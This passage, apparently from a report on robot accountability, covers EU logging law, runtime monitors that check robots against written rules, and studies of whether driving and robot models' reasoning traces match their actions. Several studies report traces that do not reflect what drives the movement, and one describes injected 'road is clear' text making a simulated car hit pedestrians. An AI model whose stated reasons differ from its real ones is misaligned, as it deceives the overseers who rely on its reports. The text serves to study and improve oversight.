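A maker might also argue that the record exists "exclusively" for the authorities and can't be used in a damages case. That argument should probably fail, because the directive's disclosure rule covers any relevant evidence and has no exception for safety logs, but it could delay a claim. The directive provides for disclosure by the parties to the case. If the record is stored only in the robot at the warehouse, the employer holds it, and the worker would need a national rule that lets courts demand evidence from non-parties.

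### What the worker can get by herself

None of the five laws gives the worker a personal right to the robot's log. Her best direct way to get data is through the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. Footage in which she is recognisable is her personal data, so she can ask whichever company controls it for a copy and should normally get an answer within a month. The company may withhold parts to protect other people or trade secrets. Motor commands and software versions are probably not personal data in most cases.

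For the accident of November 15, 2027, the possible evidence would be:

| Evidence | Law | Who can demand it, and from whom | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the safety decision | Machinery Regulation | National authority, from the maker | Until November 15, 2028 |
| Log entry for the June update | Machinery Regulation | National authority, from the maker | Until June 2032 |
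| Technical documentation, with source code where relevant | Machinery Regulation | National authority, from the maker or importer | At least until March 2037 |
| Camera images and other readings | Data Act | Employer, from the company holding the data | No minimum |
| Software component list | Cyber Resilience Act | National authority, from the maker | Not required for this robot |
| Any relevant evidence | Product Liability Directive | Worker, through a court, from the maker | No minimum of its own |
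| Footage of the worker | General Data Protection Regulation | Worker, from the company controlling it | No minimum |

The worker might also learn which software was running. Section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation requires the robot to identify its installed safety software at all times, in an easily accessible form. She or a colleague could photograph this information before the next update replaces it. Her lawyer could then ask about a specific version, although this information would not explain the accident.

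Another provision could have helped her before the accident. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must communicate to its operators what it is going to do and why. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. A colleague who only walks past it is an "exposed person", and the maker does not have to provide her with this information.

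The worker can therefore expect little more than footage of herself, and perhaps a version number, unless an authority, a court or her employer helps her. She can complain to the authority, but the logging provisions don't let her require it to request the record or to show her any response it receives.

### Whether the record would explain the decision

The Machinery Regulation requires "data on the safety related decision-making process" but does not list any fields. Suppose the record shows that, half a second before the impact, the network estimated a 31% chance that a person was ahead. The robot stops only at 50% or more, so it kept moving. The record would answer the worker's first question, because the robot had not detected her with enough confidence to stop. It would also make a brake fault an unlikely cause.

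It would not explain why the estimate was so low. To investigate, engineers would need the camera images and an exact copy of the network. They could run the images through the network again, changing one thing at a time, such as the lighting, the worker's posture or the shiny plastic wrap on a pallet behind her. If the estimate rose to 90% without the plastic wrap, they would have identified a condition that makes the network fail. The maker could then fix the problem and test the fix, even though nobody could follow the network's calculation from start to finish. The engineers would still not know how many other objects make the network fail.

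A maker could probably comply with the regulation without keeping everything such a test needs. The version log identifies the software but does not contain a copy of it, and the wording does not expressly require images. As with the ethical black box, the cost of storing video gives makers a reason to leave images out. A short clip saved after each collision or emergency stop would have been enough here, provided the robot detected that it had hit somebody.

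### Industry's objections

Machinery makers object mainly to the timing and cost of the rules. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), from the European machine tool association CECIMO and its co-signatories, asks the Commission to wait until December 11, 2027 before applying two requirements, the protection of safety software against tampering and the five-year log. The associations expect the technical standards only in late 2026 and say makers do not know what authorities want from the log. They also argue that makers would have to do much of the work twice, because the Cyber Resilience Act follows less than 11 months later.

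The associations put the cost at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. The items they list add up to €1.33 million, of which €1.2 million is for six full-time employees over two years. They estimate that duplicated requirements would cost some makers €5 million more. These figures come from the associations' own members. They cover cybersecurity work in general, so they don't show what the log itself would cost. The complaint about duplicated work is more convincing than the total, because makers will have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act anyway.

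An earlier version of the request also included a delay of at least 24 months for the independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays. According to IBF Solutions' summary, ETUC replied that the dangers of remote access to machines are not new, and that companies that have been unwilling to prepare so far would not use the extra time. That seems unfair to companies that are waiting for a standard. But uncertainty about the log is a better reason for the authorities to publish a minimum list of fields than for makers to go without a log for another year.

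The associations dropped the request about AI from their 2026 version without giving a reason. The remaining request, as worded, would not delay the one-year record of safety decisions. The EU had not granted that request by late July 2026, according to the list of changes in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

The dispute over trade secrets has centred on the Data Act. In May 2023 Siemens, SAP and other companies warned that the draft would force them to share core know-how and design data, possibly with foreign competitors. The final act includes exceptions for trade secrets and bars users from using the data to develop a competing product. A competitor would also learn very little about how to train a robot's network from a few minutes of that robot's readings.

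The weights and source code are much more valuable, but the Data Act doesn't give users a right to them. An authority or a court might obtain them, and both can keep them confidential. Article 49 of the Machinery Regulation requires everyone who applies the rules to protect trade secrets unless disclosure is in the public interest. This protection may be too strong for the injured worker, because an authority could read the record, conclude that the robot met the requirements and close the file without her ever learning what the record contained.

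## Runtime monitors: checking a robot against written rules while it works

A runtime monitor, a separate program that checks a working system's behaviour against written rules, might have prevented the warehouse worker's injury, whereas the records that European law requires would help her only after the robot had hit her. A monitor connected to a lidar could apply a simple rule, such as braking whenever any object is within a metre of the robot's front, instead of relying on the robot's neural network to recognise people. An engineer could read and test that rule without understanding the network.

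To prove in advance that a program will never break a rule, engineers have to consider everything the program could do, which is rarely feasible for a large network. Monitoring is far easier because the monitor only has to check what the robot is doing at the moment.

### Reporting a violation or taking control

Some monitors only report violations. On the Newag trains, for example, a monitor could have applied the rule that the inverters must supply voltage within a few seconds if the driver demands power and the computer shows no fault. It would have logged the date, the time to the second and the train's position at the first violation. That log would have been useful evidence. The monitor would also have reported the violation immediately, unlike a recorder that is only read afterwards, but the train still would not have moved.

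Other monitors can hand control to a simpler program, a design engineers call Simplex. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008). Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that they cannot verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items, then run a quick check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct.

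A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the command would lead to. If it could, the monitor allows the command. Otherwise, the monitor rejects it.

The monitor therefore has to act before the robot breaks the rule. By Serve's figures, one of its delivery robots needs about 20 centimetres to stop from 1.4 metres a second. If the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react, the robot covers another 14 centimetres. A person walking towards it at the same speed covers about 54 centimetres before the robot stops. To avoid a collision, the monitor must start reacting while the person is at least 88 centimetres away.

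Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older, well-understood one can handle. The backup doesn't need to fly as well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same point about learned controllers. The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, so it can be simple enough to verify.

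*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) tested the design on a small wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. The monitor and the backup controller ran on the same computer as the network, but in an isolated section without internet access. Both used only the lidar, because distances estimated from camera images are less reliable. The monitor divided the space around the rover into three zones. An obstacle in the outer zone limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second, and one in the middle zone limited it to 1 metre a second. If anything entered the inner zone, the rover stopped until a person allowed it to continue.

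When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within 100 milliseconds. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more than usual, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

The side zones were a weak point. Nesti and colleagues kept them small because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many unnecessary stops. They considered this safe partly because the network could not normally command more than 1 metre a second. But small zones give less protection if an attacker removes that limit, and one successful run at double speed is little evidence that they would still be safe.

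A cautious monitor can also keep the main controller from using much of its ability. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce this restriction for mobile robots by choosing among several backup controllers according to the situation. In their tests, the design stayed safe when they introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

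Simplex requires a safe fallback, and stopping isn't always safe. Serve's robot caused a collision by stopping suddenly in front of Mark Chaney's scooter, and Cruise's robotaxi dragged a woman during a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk. A fallback would be even harder to design for a humanoid halfway down a staircase with a pan of hot soup.

### How ROSMonitoring intercepts messages

Many robots run on the Robot Operating System (ROS), which, despite its name, is mainly a way for a robot's programs to exchange messages. One program might publish lidar readings, for example, while another asks the arm to move. ROSMonitoring, a free tool from university researchers, places a monitor between these programs. It works as follows:

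1. An engineer lists the messages to check and chooses whether the monitor should only log them or also block violations.
2. ROSMonitoring generates the monitor and reroutes the chosen messages through it.
3. While the robot works, the monitor converts each message to a standard text format and sends it to a separate program, the oracle, which contains the rules.
4. The oracle replies that the message is acceptable or that it violates a rule.
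5. The monitor forwards acceptable messages. If it finds a violation, it issues a warning, and if the engineer chose blocking, it also withholds the message.

Because the oracle is separate, engineers can change the rules, or even the language they write them in, without touching the robot's own programs.

Blocking a message does not necessarily stop the robot. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extended the tool to long-running tasks such as driving to a destination, which ROS calls actions. Each action involves a request, an acceptance, progress reports and a result. If a request breaks a rule, the monitor can reject it before the robot starts. Once the robot has accepted the request, blocking its progress reports would only hide what it was doing, so the monitor has to send a cancellation instead. This works only if the robot's software carries out the cancellation,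 whereas a Simplex monitor can cut off the main controller.

### Two case studies and the delay

In *ROSMonitoring 2.0*, Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues (2024) used an earlier version on the battery system of a firefighting drone. One program reported the remaining charge, a second classified it as healthy, low or critical, and a third set the colour of a warning light. The rules required each classification to match the reported charge and each change of status to reach the light within a set time.

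The messages often reached the monitor in the wrong order, so it frequently reported violations that had not happened. The researchers fixed this by making the monitor hold messages until it could sort them by the time they were sent. Its verdicts were then always correct. But the monitor could release nothing until at least one message of every kind had arrived, and requests to change the light sometimes waited a long time. Without sorting, the monitor added a negligible delay. Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues conclude that sorting suits safety-critical systems where speed matters less. It is therefore unsuitable for most situations in which a robot is about to hit someone.

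Paltrinieri and Ferrando tested their version on a simulated robot with wheels, an arm and a gripper. Separate programs controlled the driving and the arm, and neither took account of what the other was doing. The researchers wrote three rules:

- the robot may start driving only if its arm is in one of two compact positions;
- the arm may not start a new movement while the robot is driving;
- the gripper may not start to open while the robot is driving.

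In one test, the robot picked up a box and set off towards a point five metres away. After two metres, another program sent a request to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot continued to its destination. In the other test, the monitor blocked an arm movement in the same way. The tests show that the mechanism works, but they covered only two violations, both of which the researchers had planned.

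They measured the delay separately, using short calculations instead of robot movements. With one pair of programs, the monitor added roughly 5 to 8 milliseconds per action. In the heaviest test, 400 actions took 8.77 seconds with the monitor and 0.88 without it, a difference of about 20 milliseconds per action. The median test took 6.5 times as long with the monitor.

That ratio is high mostly because the calculations were so short. An extra 20 milliseconds would lengthen a five-second arm movement by only 0.4%, though it would matter more for a controller that sends hundreds of commands a second. The overhead in real use could also be higher than measured here, because the oracle in this test approved every message without evaluating a rule, and the robot never had two actions under way at once.

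### A speed rule in signal temporal logic

The three driving rules are either satisfied or broken. For distances and speeds, it also helps to know by how much. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measurements that change over time, gives each rule a margin, which researchers call its robustness. The margin is positive when the robot satisfies the rule and negative when it breaks the rule.

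Take the rule that whenever a person is nearer than 0.5 metres, the robot's speed must be at most 0.25 metres a second. In other words, at every moment either the distance d is at least 0.5 or the speed v is at most 0.25:

always (d ≥ 0.5 or v ≤ 0.25)

Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on a free monitoring tool, set out how to calculate the margin. Each condition has its own margin, which is the gap between the measurement and its limit. For "or", the monitor takes the larger of the two, since satisfying one condition is enough:

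margin = max(d − 0.5, 0.25 − v)

If one metre and one metre a second count as equal amounts, three readings give:

| Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | d − 0.5 | 0.25 − v | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

At the first reading, the robot is moving fast but the person is far enough away. At the second, the person is close but the robot is moving slowly enough. The robot breaks the rule at the third reading. Because the rule uses "always", the monitor takes the lowest margin so far, so the margin for the whole record is −0.06.

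The margin's size depends on how the engineer scales the units. Dividing each gap by its limit gives margins of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. Scaling cannot turn a pass into a violation, but it can change which readings fall below a warning threshold. For example, an engineer who wants the robot to slow down before it breaks the rule could set a warning for margins below 0.1. The second reading would trigger that warning before the division but not after it.

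Rules that give the robot time to respond are harder to enforce. If the robot has one second to slow down after a person comes close, the monitor can't be sure of a violation until that second is over. Yamaguchi and colleagues' monitor waits for all the necessary readings before deciding whether such a rule was broken. This is fine for a log, but a monitor that has to prevent the violation needs a stricter rule about the robot's current state. The calculation itself is quick, taking about half a millisecond per reading in the slowest version they tested on a desktop computer.

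They also used margins to locate a fault in a simulation of a Toyota service robot. Separate rules covered the robot's perception, its planned path, how closely it followed that path, and its distance from obstacles. When the researchers sabotaged the path planner, the robot hit a desk. The margin for the planned path became negative before the margin for distance from obstacles, and the other two stayed positive. An investigator with that record would know to examine the planner first.

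### Monitoring learned policies

Rules of this kind apply to a learned policy as easily as to ordinary software, because checking them doesn't require knowing how the policy chose a movement. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test seven learned policies on simulated household tasks. Most were vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. One rule requires a robot that has touched raw food to be sanitised before it touches anything clean. Checking only the finished meal would miss a violation, so the monitor followed each task step by step.

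Policies often broke rules while completing the task. Failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations as successful ones per occasion on which a rule applied. But in plating and serving tasks, successful attempts had about 0.10 violations per occasion, compared with about 0.06 for all attempts. A buyer who looked only at success rates would misjudge how safely these robots serve food.

On one set of simple tabletop tasks, the more successful policies were also much safer. On a larger set of kitchen tasks, they were if anything slightly less safe, but that comparison covers only five policies and the result could easily be due to chance. The risk rose on longer kitchen tasks, from about 0.03 violations per occasion to about 0.075.

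These monitors measure violations but do not prevent them. The monitor in *MANIGUARD* (2026), another test of learned policies, also "observes and never intervenes". Other researchers try to predict failures from a network's internal activity, as in *Progress Probes* (2026).

### Comparing the robot's actions with the task

A robot can obey every rule about speed and contact and still do its job badly. For example, a laboratory robot might skip a step in a test while moving slowly and touching nobody. Execution tracing checks for such errors by comparing what the robot does with a model of the task.

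A European project called TraceBot developed such a system for sterility testing, which checks medical products for microbes. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's three layers. The first records how the robot identified each object, including the methods it tried and how confident it was. The second simulates the expected result of an action in a digital copy of the laboratory, then compares it with what the cameras show afterwards. If the expected and observed results differ, the system generates an explanation.

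The third layer, RobAuditor, checks whether the robot carried out the task correctly. It selects suitable checking programs for the situation and combines their results into four outputs:

- a yes-or-no decision on whether the task succeeded;
- its confidence in that decision;
- an explanation;
- if the task failed, possibly a plan for recovery.

RobAuditor also compiles an audit trail of the robot's activities. The underlying records carry cryptographic fingerprints, so later changes can be detected. CORDIS's *Automating pharmaceutical laboratory environments*, the EU's summary of the project, adds that the system can detect errors during a task and support analysis afterwards.

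Alt and colleagues say that this documentation eliminates the black-box problem. That may be roughly true of their robots, whose software follows named steps that it can record. A learned policy that turns images directly into movements has no such steps, so tracing could show that it had put a bottle in the wrong place, but not why. The method also needs a detailed model of the task and the room, which is realistic for a sterility test but much less so for a delivery robot on a busy pavement.

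### What a monitor can miss

A monitor can miss a violation if the robot's measurements are wrong. In the third reading of the speed example, the person was 0.40 metres away and the robot was moving at 0.31 metres a second. If the robot had estimated the distance as 0.60 metres, the margin would have been 0.10 instead of −0.06, and the monitor would have recorded a pass. Cruise's software had not identified the woman as a person while the robotaxi was dragging her, so a rule against moving near a pedestrian would not have stopped it.

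This problem doesn't appear in simulation, because the monitor can read every object's exact position from the simulator. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their monitors do this and that real sensors are noisy and can fail. Giving the monitor its own sensor helps, as with the rover's lidar. In *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026), Hoxha, Schön and colleagues instead train a monitor to estimate margins from camera images, with a statistical bound on the error. Such bounds generally hold only if the robot works in conditions like those in the calibration data, so they may not hold in an unusual scene.

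Rules also cover only the situations their writers anticipated. Paltrinieri and Ferrando's three rules, as written, seem to leave a gap. Suppose the robot is standing still with its arm folded, and a program asks the arm to extend. The robot isn't driving, so the monitor allows it. A moment later, another program asks the robot to drive. The arm is still folded, so the monitor allows that too, and the robot drives off with its arm extending. A fourth rule against driving while an arm movement is unfinished would close the gap.

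Outsiders may be unable to install a monitor on a robot with closed software. ROSMonitoring has to change how the robot's programs start so that their messages pass through the monitor, but on the Unitree G1, the files that determine which programs run are encrypted. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a monitor can keep a system safe without any inside information about its controllers. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But such a monitor has to receive each command before the machine carries it out, and a closed robot may not allow that.

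An owner could monitor a closed robot from outside, for example with a lidar on the warehouse wall that measures the robot's speed and distance from people. This needs no help from the maker and doesn't depend on the robot's own perception. But it works only where the owner has installed sensors, and the monitor would need access to an emergency stop to halt the robot.

Manufacturers could make monitoring much easier without publishing their source code or weights. They would need to provide a reliable way to stop the robot and a few live signals in a documented format, such as its speed, the position of the nearest person it has detected and its next command. A hospital or warehouse could then write its own rules and check every robot it buys against them. The buyer would have to trust the signals to some extent, but could compare the speed and position readings with its own measurements.

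## Robots that state their reasons, and whether those reasons are the real ones

A runtime monitor can catch a robot that is about to break a rule, but it cannot show why the robot's software chose that movement. Some newer robots and driving systems generate a short explanation before they move, called a reasoning trace, such as "stop for the stop sign ahead". If the trace determines the movement, a bystander could read it to learn what the robot is about to do, and an investigator could read it to learn why the robot acted. Otherwise, it could give both of them a convincing but wrong explanation.

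### From pictures to movement

These systems run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Gong and colleagues describe planning and choosing actions as separate functions, but one of these models covers both, so there may be no separate plan to inspect. The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes a family of driving models called Alpamayo. They work in three steps:

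1. An encoder converts the camera images into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each stand for a small piece of the input. The instruction and the car's recent movements also become tokens.
2. A large network trained on images and text processes all the tokens together. It then writes the trace one token at a time.
3. A smaller network, the action expert, generates the path. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced the design, a path consists of 64 points a tenth of a second apart, which the model represents as 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature.

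The action expert starts with random numbers and gradually turns them into a path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), engineers train it by mixing a real path a with random noise ε in varying proportions:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the path. Suppose one of the accelerations should be 2 and the noise is −1. The difference is 3, so ten steps of 0.3 lead from −1 to 2. On the road, the network has to estimate the direction from the scene for all 128 numbers at once, because the right answer is not available.

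At every layer, the action expert can use the larger network's stored results for the images, the recent movements and the instruction, as well as for the trace. The trace is therefore only one of several influences on the car's path, and nothing in the design forces the car to do what the trace describes.

Anyone can download Alpamayo's code and weights, but reading them would not reveal what the car will do. The largest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion weights. The code mostly specifies how to combine them with the input, and it contains no line about when to brake for a cyclist. With a powerful enough computer, an outsider can run the model on a recorded scene and get a path, but the path might be different if it were raining or the cyclist were a metre further left.

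The same scene can produce different results because the model picks the words of the trace and the starting noise partly at random. NVIDIA's sample program fixes the seed, the number that determines these random choices, so the results repeat. To replay a crash exactly, an investigator would need the seed, images and software version the car used.

### Three systems that write before they act

The approach goes back to 2024, when Zawalski, Chen and colleagues published *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA, an open model for robot arms, to write out before each movement its plan, the current step, the next motion, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects in the image. Other AI models added this text to existing recordings, so the researchers needed no new robot data. The success rate on difficult, unfamiliar tasks rose by 28 percentage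 points. A person could also correct the robot by editing the text.

Google DeepMind adopted the idea in its Gemini Robotics models. The company announced that version 1.5 "thinks before taking action and shows its process" (Google DeepMind, 2025), and claims that this improves the robot's actions. The latest version, Gemini Robotics 2, has three models: one that makes detailed plans, one that turns images and language into motor control, and a lighter version of the second that runs on the robot itself. Developers have to join a waiting list for early access, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Most outsiders therefore can't run the model, let alone alter its traces to test the effect.

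Alpamayo is much more open. Its trace is usually a single sentence that links a driving decision to a cause, such as slowing down because of speed bumps ahead. Earlier collections of driving explanations often contained vague advice to be careful, or irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. NVIDIA had people and AI models work together to write more specific explanations. The first Alpamayo model learned to imitate these explanations. Further training rewarded it for traces that a larger model rated highly and for paths that matched the trace.

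On difficult cases, NVIDIA's model, which writes a reasoning trace, planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that output only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These are NVIDIA's own results, but they are a good reason to have the model write a trace even if nobody reads it.

Alpamayo 2 Super can also answer questions about a scene and mark the objects it refers to. NVIDIA suggests using the traces to find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or path generation, but one of its own results is a reason for caution. On NVIDIA's test of driving explanations, Alpamayo 2 Super scored 0.433, while GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that was not driving, scored 0.502. Explaining driving well is evidently a separate skill from driving, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation affected the path.

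NVIDIA's method of producing new training explanations raises a similar doubt. Alpamayo 2 Super can write them automatically, and by default it is given the path the car went on to take, so it explains a manoeuvre that has already happened, often one made by a human driver. A model trained on these explanations learns what a sensible reason for a manoeuvre looks like, but that reason may differ from what causes its own network to produce the same manoeuvre.

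When NVIDIA (2026) launched the Alpamayo family in January, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it would allow cars to "explain their driving decisions". But the company intended the models to be used to train smaller ones, not to run in the car. The small version, Alpamayo 2 Edge, followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports that it has a backbone of 2 billion weights and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to turn images into a path. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels between 2.1 and 2.5 metres in that time.

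Alpamayo 2 Edge saves computing time by writing a reason only when the model determines that one is needed. This is sensible, since writing always takes time, as *ThinkingVLA* (2026) acknowledges about its own robot model. But if the model treats a dangerous scene as routine, investigators may find no trace of the decision that mattered most. Robots other than cars may soon have the same problem, since NVIDIA (2026) published instructions on December 3 for using Alpamayo to steer them.

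### What makes a stated reason faithful

A robot's reasoning trace is faithful if the stated reason is the one that produced the action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from usefulness, because writing a trace can improve a robot's performance even if the trace doesn't reflect how the network chose the movement.

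A trace can also report a robot's reasoning faithfully and still be false about the world. In San Francisco, a Cruise robotaxi wrongly registered a side impact and pulled over because of it, dragging a woman along the street. If it had written "pulling over after a side collision", it would have misdescribed the collision but given the software's actual reason for pulling over, so investigators would have known on the first night which error to look for.

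Foutter and colleagues define the strictest kind of faithfulness as a chain:

images → description of the scene → justification → decision → path

Each step must depend only on the step before it. If somebody replaces the decision "keep lane" with "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the cameras show. Alpamayo's design doesn't guarantee this, because the action expert can use the images directly.

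It is easier to check whether the steps agree with one another. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs, such as whether the justification fits the description and whether the path fits the decision. An answer passes only if all five pairs agree. Training their own driving model for agreement raised the share of its answers on German roads that passed from 27.7% to 61.4%.

A robot's stated reason must agree with its path to be faithful, but agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, because a network could work out the path from the images and separately write a sentence that fits. To find out whether the sentence affects the path, researchers have to intervene. They can replace the sentence and keep the scene the same, or remove the object the sentence mentions and run the model again.

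Replacing the text can itself disturb a network, so these tests need controls. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, first measure how far the path moves when they reword the sentence without changing its meaning. They subtract this from the movement caused by a change in meaning:

effect of meaning = shift after the edit − shift after the rewording

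They also black out the cameras to measure how far the path moves without images. For Alpamayo 1.5, a reversed or otherwise altered decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a rewording did. Blacking out the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. By this measure, the meaning of the sentence had about a fifth of the influence of the images.

### Driving models under test

Some of the clearest evidence of an unfaithful trace comes from ORION, a driving model that answers three rounds of questions about the scene before it produces a path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber, found that ORION's stated intentions matched its speed changes in 74% to 100% of cases, so the model would have seemed trustworthy to anyone who only compared its words with its driving.

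The researchers then took a trace that had preceded braking and inserted it at other moments, when the road was empty. The predicted path usually became shorter, which was consistent with the model using the text's meaning. Next, they tried the same words in random order, and then a trace made of one repeated word.

| Text inserted | Share of moments with a shorter path | Average change in distance after 3 seconds |
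|---|---|---|
| The braking trace | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words, shuffled | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning. A trace that called for acceleration made ORION brake. Using different edits, Manalu and colleagues similarly found that telling ORION to do the opposite had no more effect than rewording the sentence. The text and the driving agreed because both responded to the same images.

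Alpamayo 1.5 gave nearly the opposite result in the Uber study. Its words matched its driving less often, but text about a pedestrian or a car in the way made it slow down, and text about accelerating made it go further. When the researchers kept inserting a sentence about a car ahead, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds.

This influence can be dangerous. The researchers put an obstacle on the simulated road and repeatedly inserted a statement that the road was clear. The car always stopped without the false statement. When the statement was inserted, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but it never hit a stopped car that filled the lane.

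Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the more the text controls the driving, the better it explains the driving, but the more harm a mistake in the text can do, including causing a crash. That seems right for current designs, although an independent safety controller like the one described in the previous section could limit that harm.

The Uber results probably exaggerate how much Alpamayo relies on its text. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it in a simulator with images unlike those in its training, so they treat the effect sizes as upper limits. Manalu and colleagues used real footage in the model's normal format and found a weaker link between its text and its driving. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls the reasoning of the driving models it tested "functionally decorative". It inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into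 the same scenes, and the models' paths stayed almost identical as long as the models had either the images or the car's recent movements.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether Alpamayo 1.5 went in the direction its trace stated. When the trace mentioned moving left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. For AutoVLA, another driving model, the path matched the trace in 187 of 202 cases in one set of scenes.

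The way direction was measured may explain part of the gap. The measurement compares the side where the path ends with the stated direction, and Alpamayo's sentences often describe a small shift within the lane. A car that edges left around a lorry on a right-hand bend still ends up further right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about seven metres apart, so many of them were probably turns, where the direction is hard to mistake. Still, a passenger who read "nudge left" would learn very little about where the car was going.

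Changing the scene gave a more encouraging result. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a trace had named, the new traces consistently stopped mentioning it. The traces therefore depended on what was in the images, although the path did not always match the new traces.

The models did much worse when a hazard was added. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to put fires, oncoming cars and falling cyclists into 66 street scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the hazard appropriately in 17% of cases, changed its path appropriately in 15%, and did both for the right reason in under 5%. In one scene its trace included a plan to yield to a cyclist, but its path had it steer without slowing down.

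The paper's own model, trained to make its words and actions agree, did both in 7.6% of the 66 scenes, which the paper reports as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is five successes against about three, too few to show that the training helped. None of the models had been trained on generated images, so the low scores reflect the unfamiliar images more than how the models handle ordinary driving.

### Correcting the reason before the robot acts

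If a trace does influence the movement, correcting a bad one should make the robot safer. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to read the images and the unfinished trace and estimate whether the finished trace would be correct. If the estimate was low, this model pushed the driving model towards better words. Another AI model marked a trace correct if its claims matched the scene and the proposed behaviour was appropriate.

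The share of correct traces from Alpamayo 1.5 rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. On 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

The improvement was smaller across all 888 drives, where the collision rate fell from 16.2% to 15.3%. Converting the percentages into numbers of drives shows that collisions fell from 46 to 32 in the difficult group but rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588 drives. The overall improvement could be due to chance. The correction also made each decision about 80% slower, at more than two seconds on a powerful processor, which is far too long for a moving car.

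The checker may be more useful than the correction because it needs only the images and the text, so an outsider could run it on any robot that made both available. At the measured error rate, 241 of 1,000 traces would be wrong. The checker would flag 208 of those, along with 78 correct traces, so about a quarter of its warnings would be false alarms.

The same researchers tried the method on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a simulated robot arm, and found that better reasons did not improve its success rate. The share of correct claims about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, while the success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

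When DeepThinkVLA wrote in its trace that the arm would grasp or release an object, the gripper moved that way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be real mismatches, since a robot can write that it will grasp an object while its hand is still approaching it. But that would not explain why the gripper moved the opposite way more often than the stated way.

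Karnik and colleagues then replaced the traces in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86 with its own traces, 89 with correct ones, 90 with gibberish and 91 with none. These differences are too small to rank the four conditions, but the results show that the robot could work about as well without any intelligible reason. A supervisor may therefore be unable to correct the robot by editing its text.

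*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) used the same model and found that corrupting its reasoning traces did the most harm in one set of ten tabletop tasks. In that set, the same objects are in the same places and only the goal changes, so the image doesn't show what to do. Perhaps the model relies on its text mainly in such cases.

*Do What You Say* (2025) takes a more practical approach to the gap between words and actions: its system generates several possible movements and selects one that fits the written plan. The plan still may not explain how the network produced those options, but people nearby could at least rely on it to predict what the robot will do.

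### Language models and unacknowledged hints

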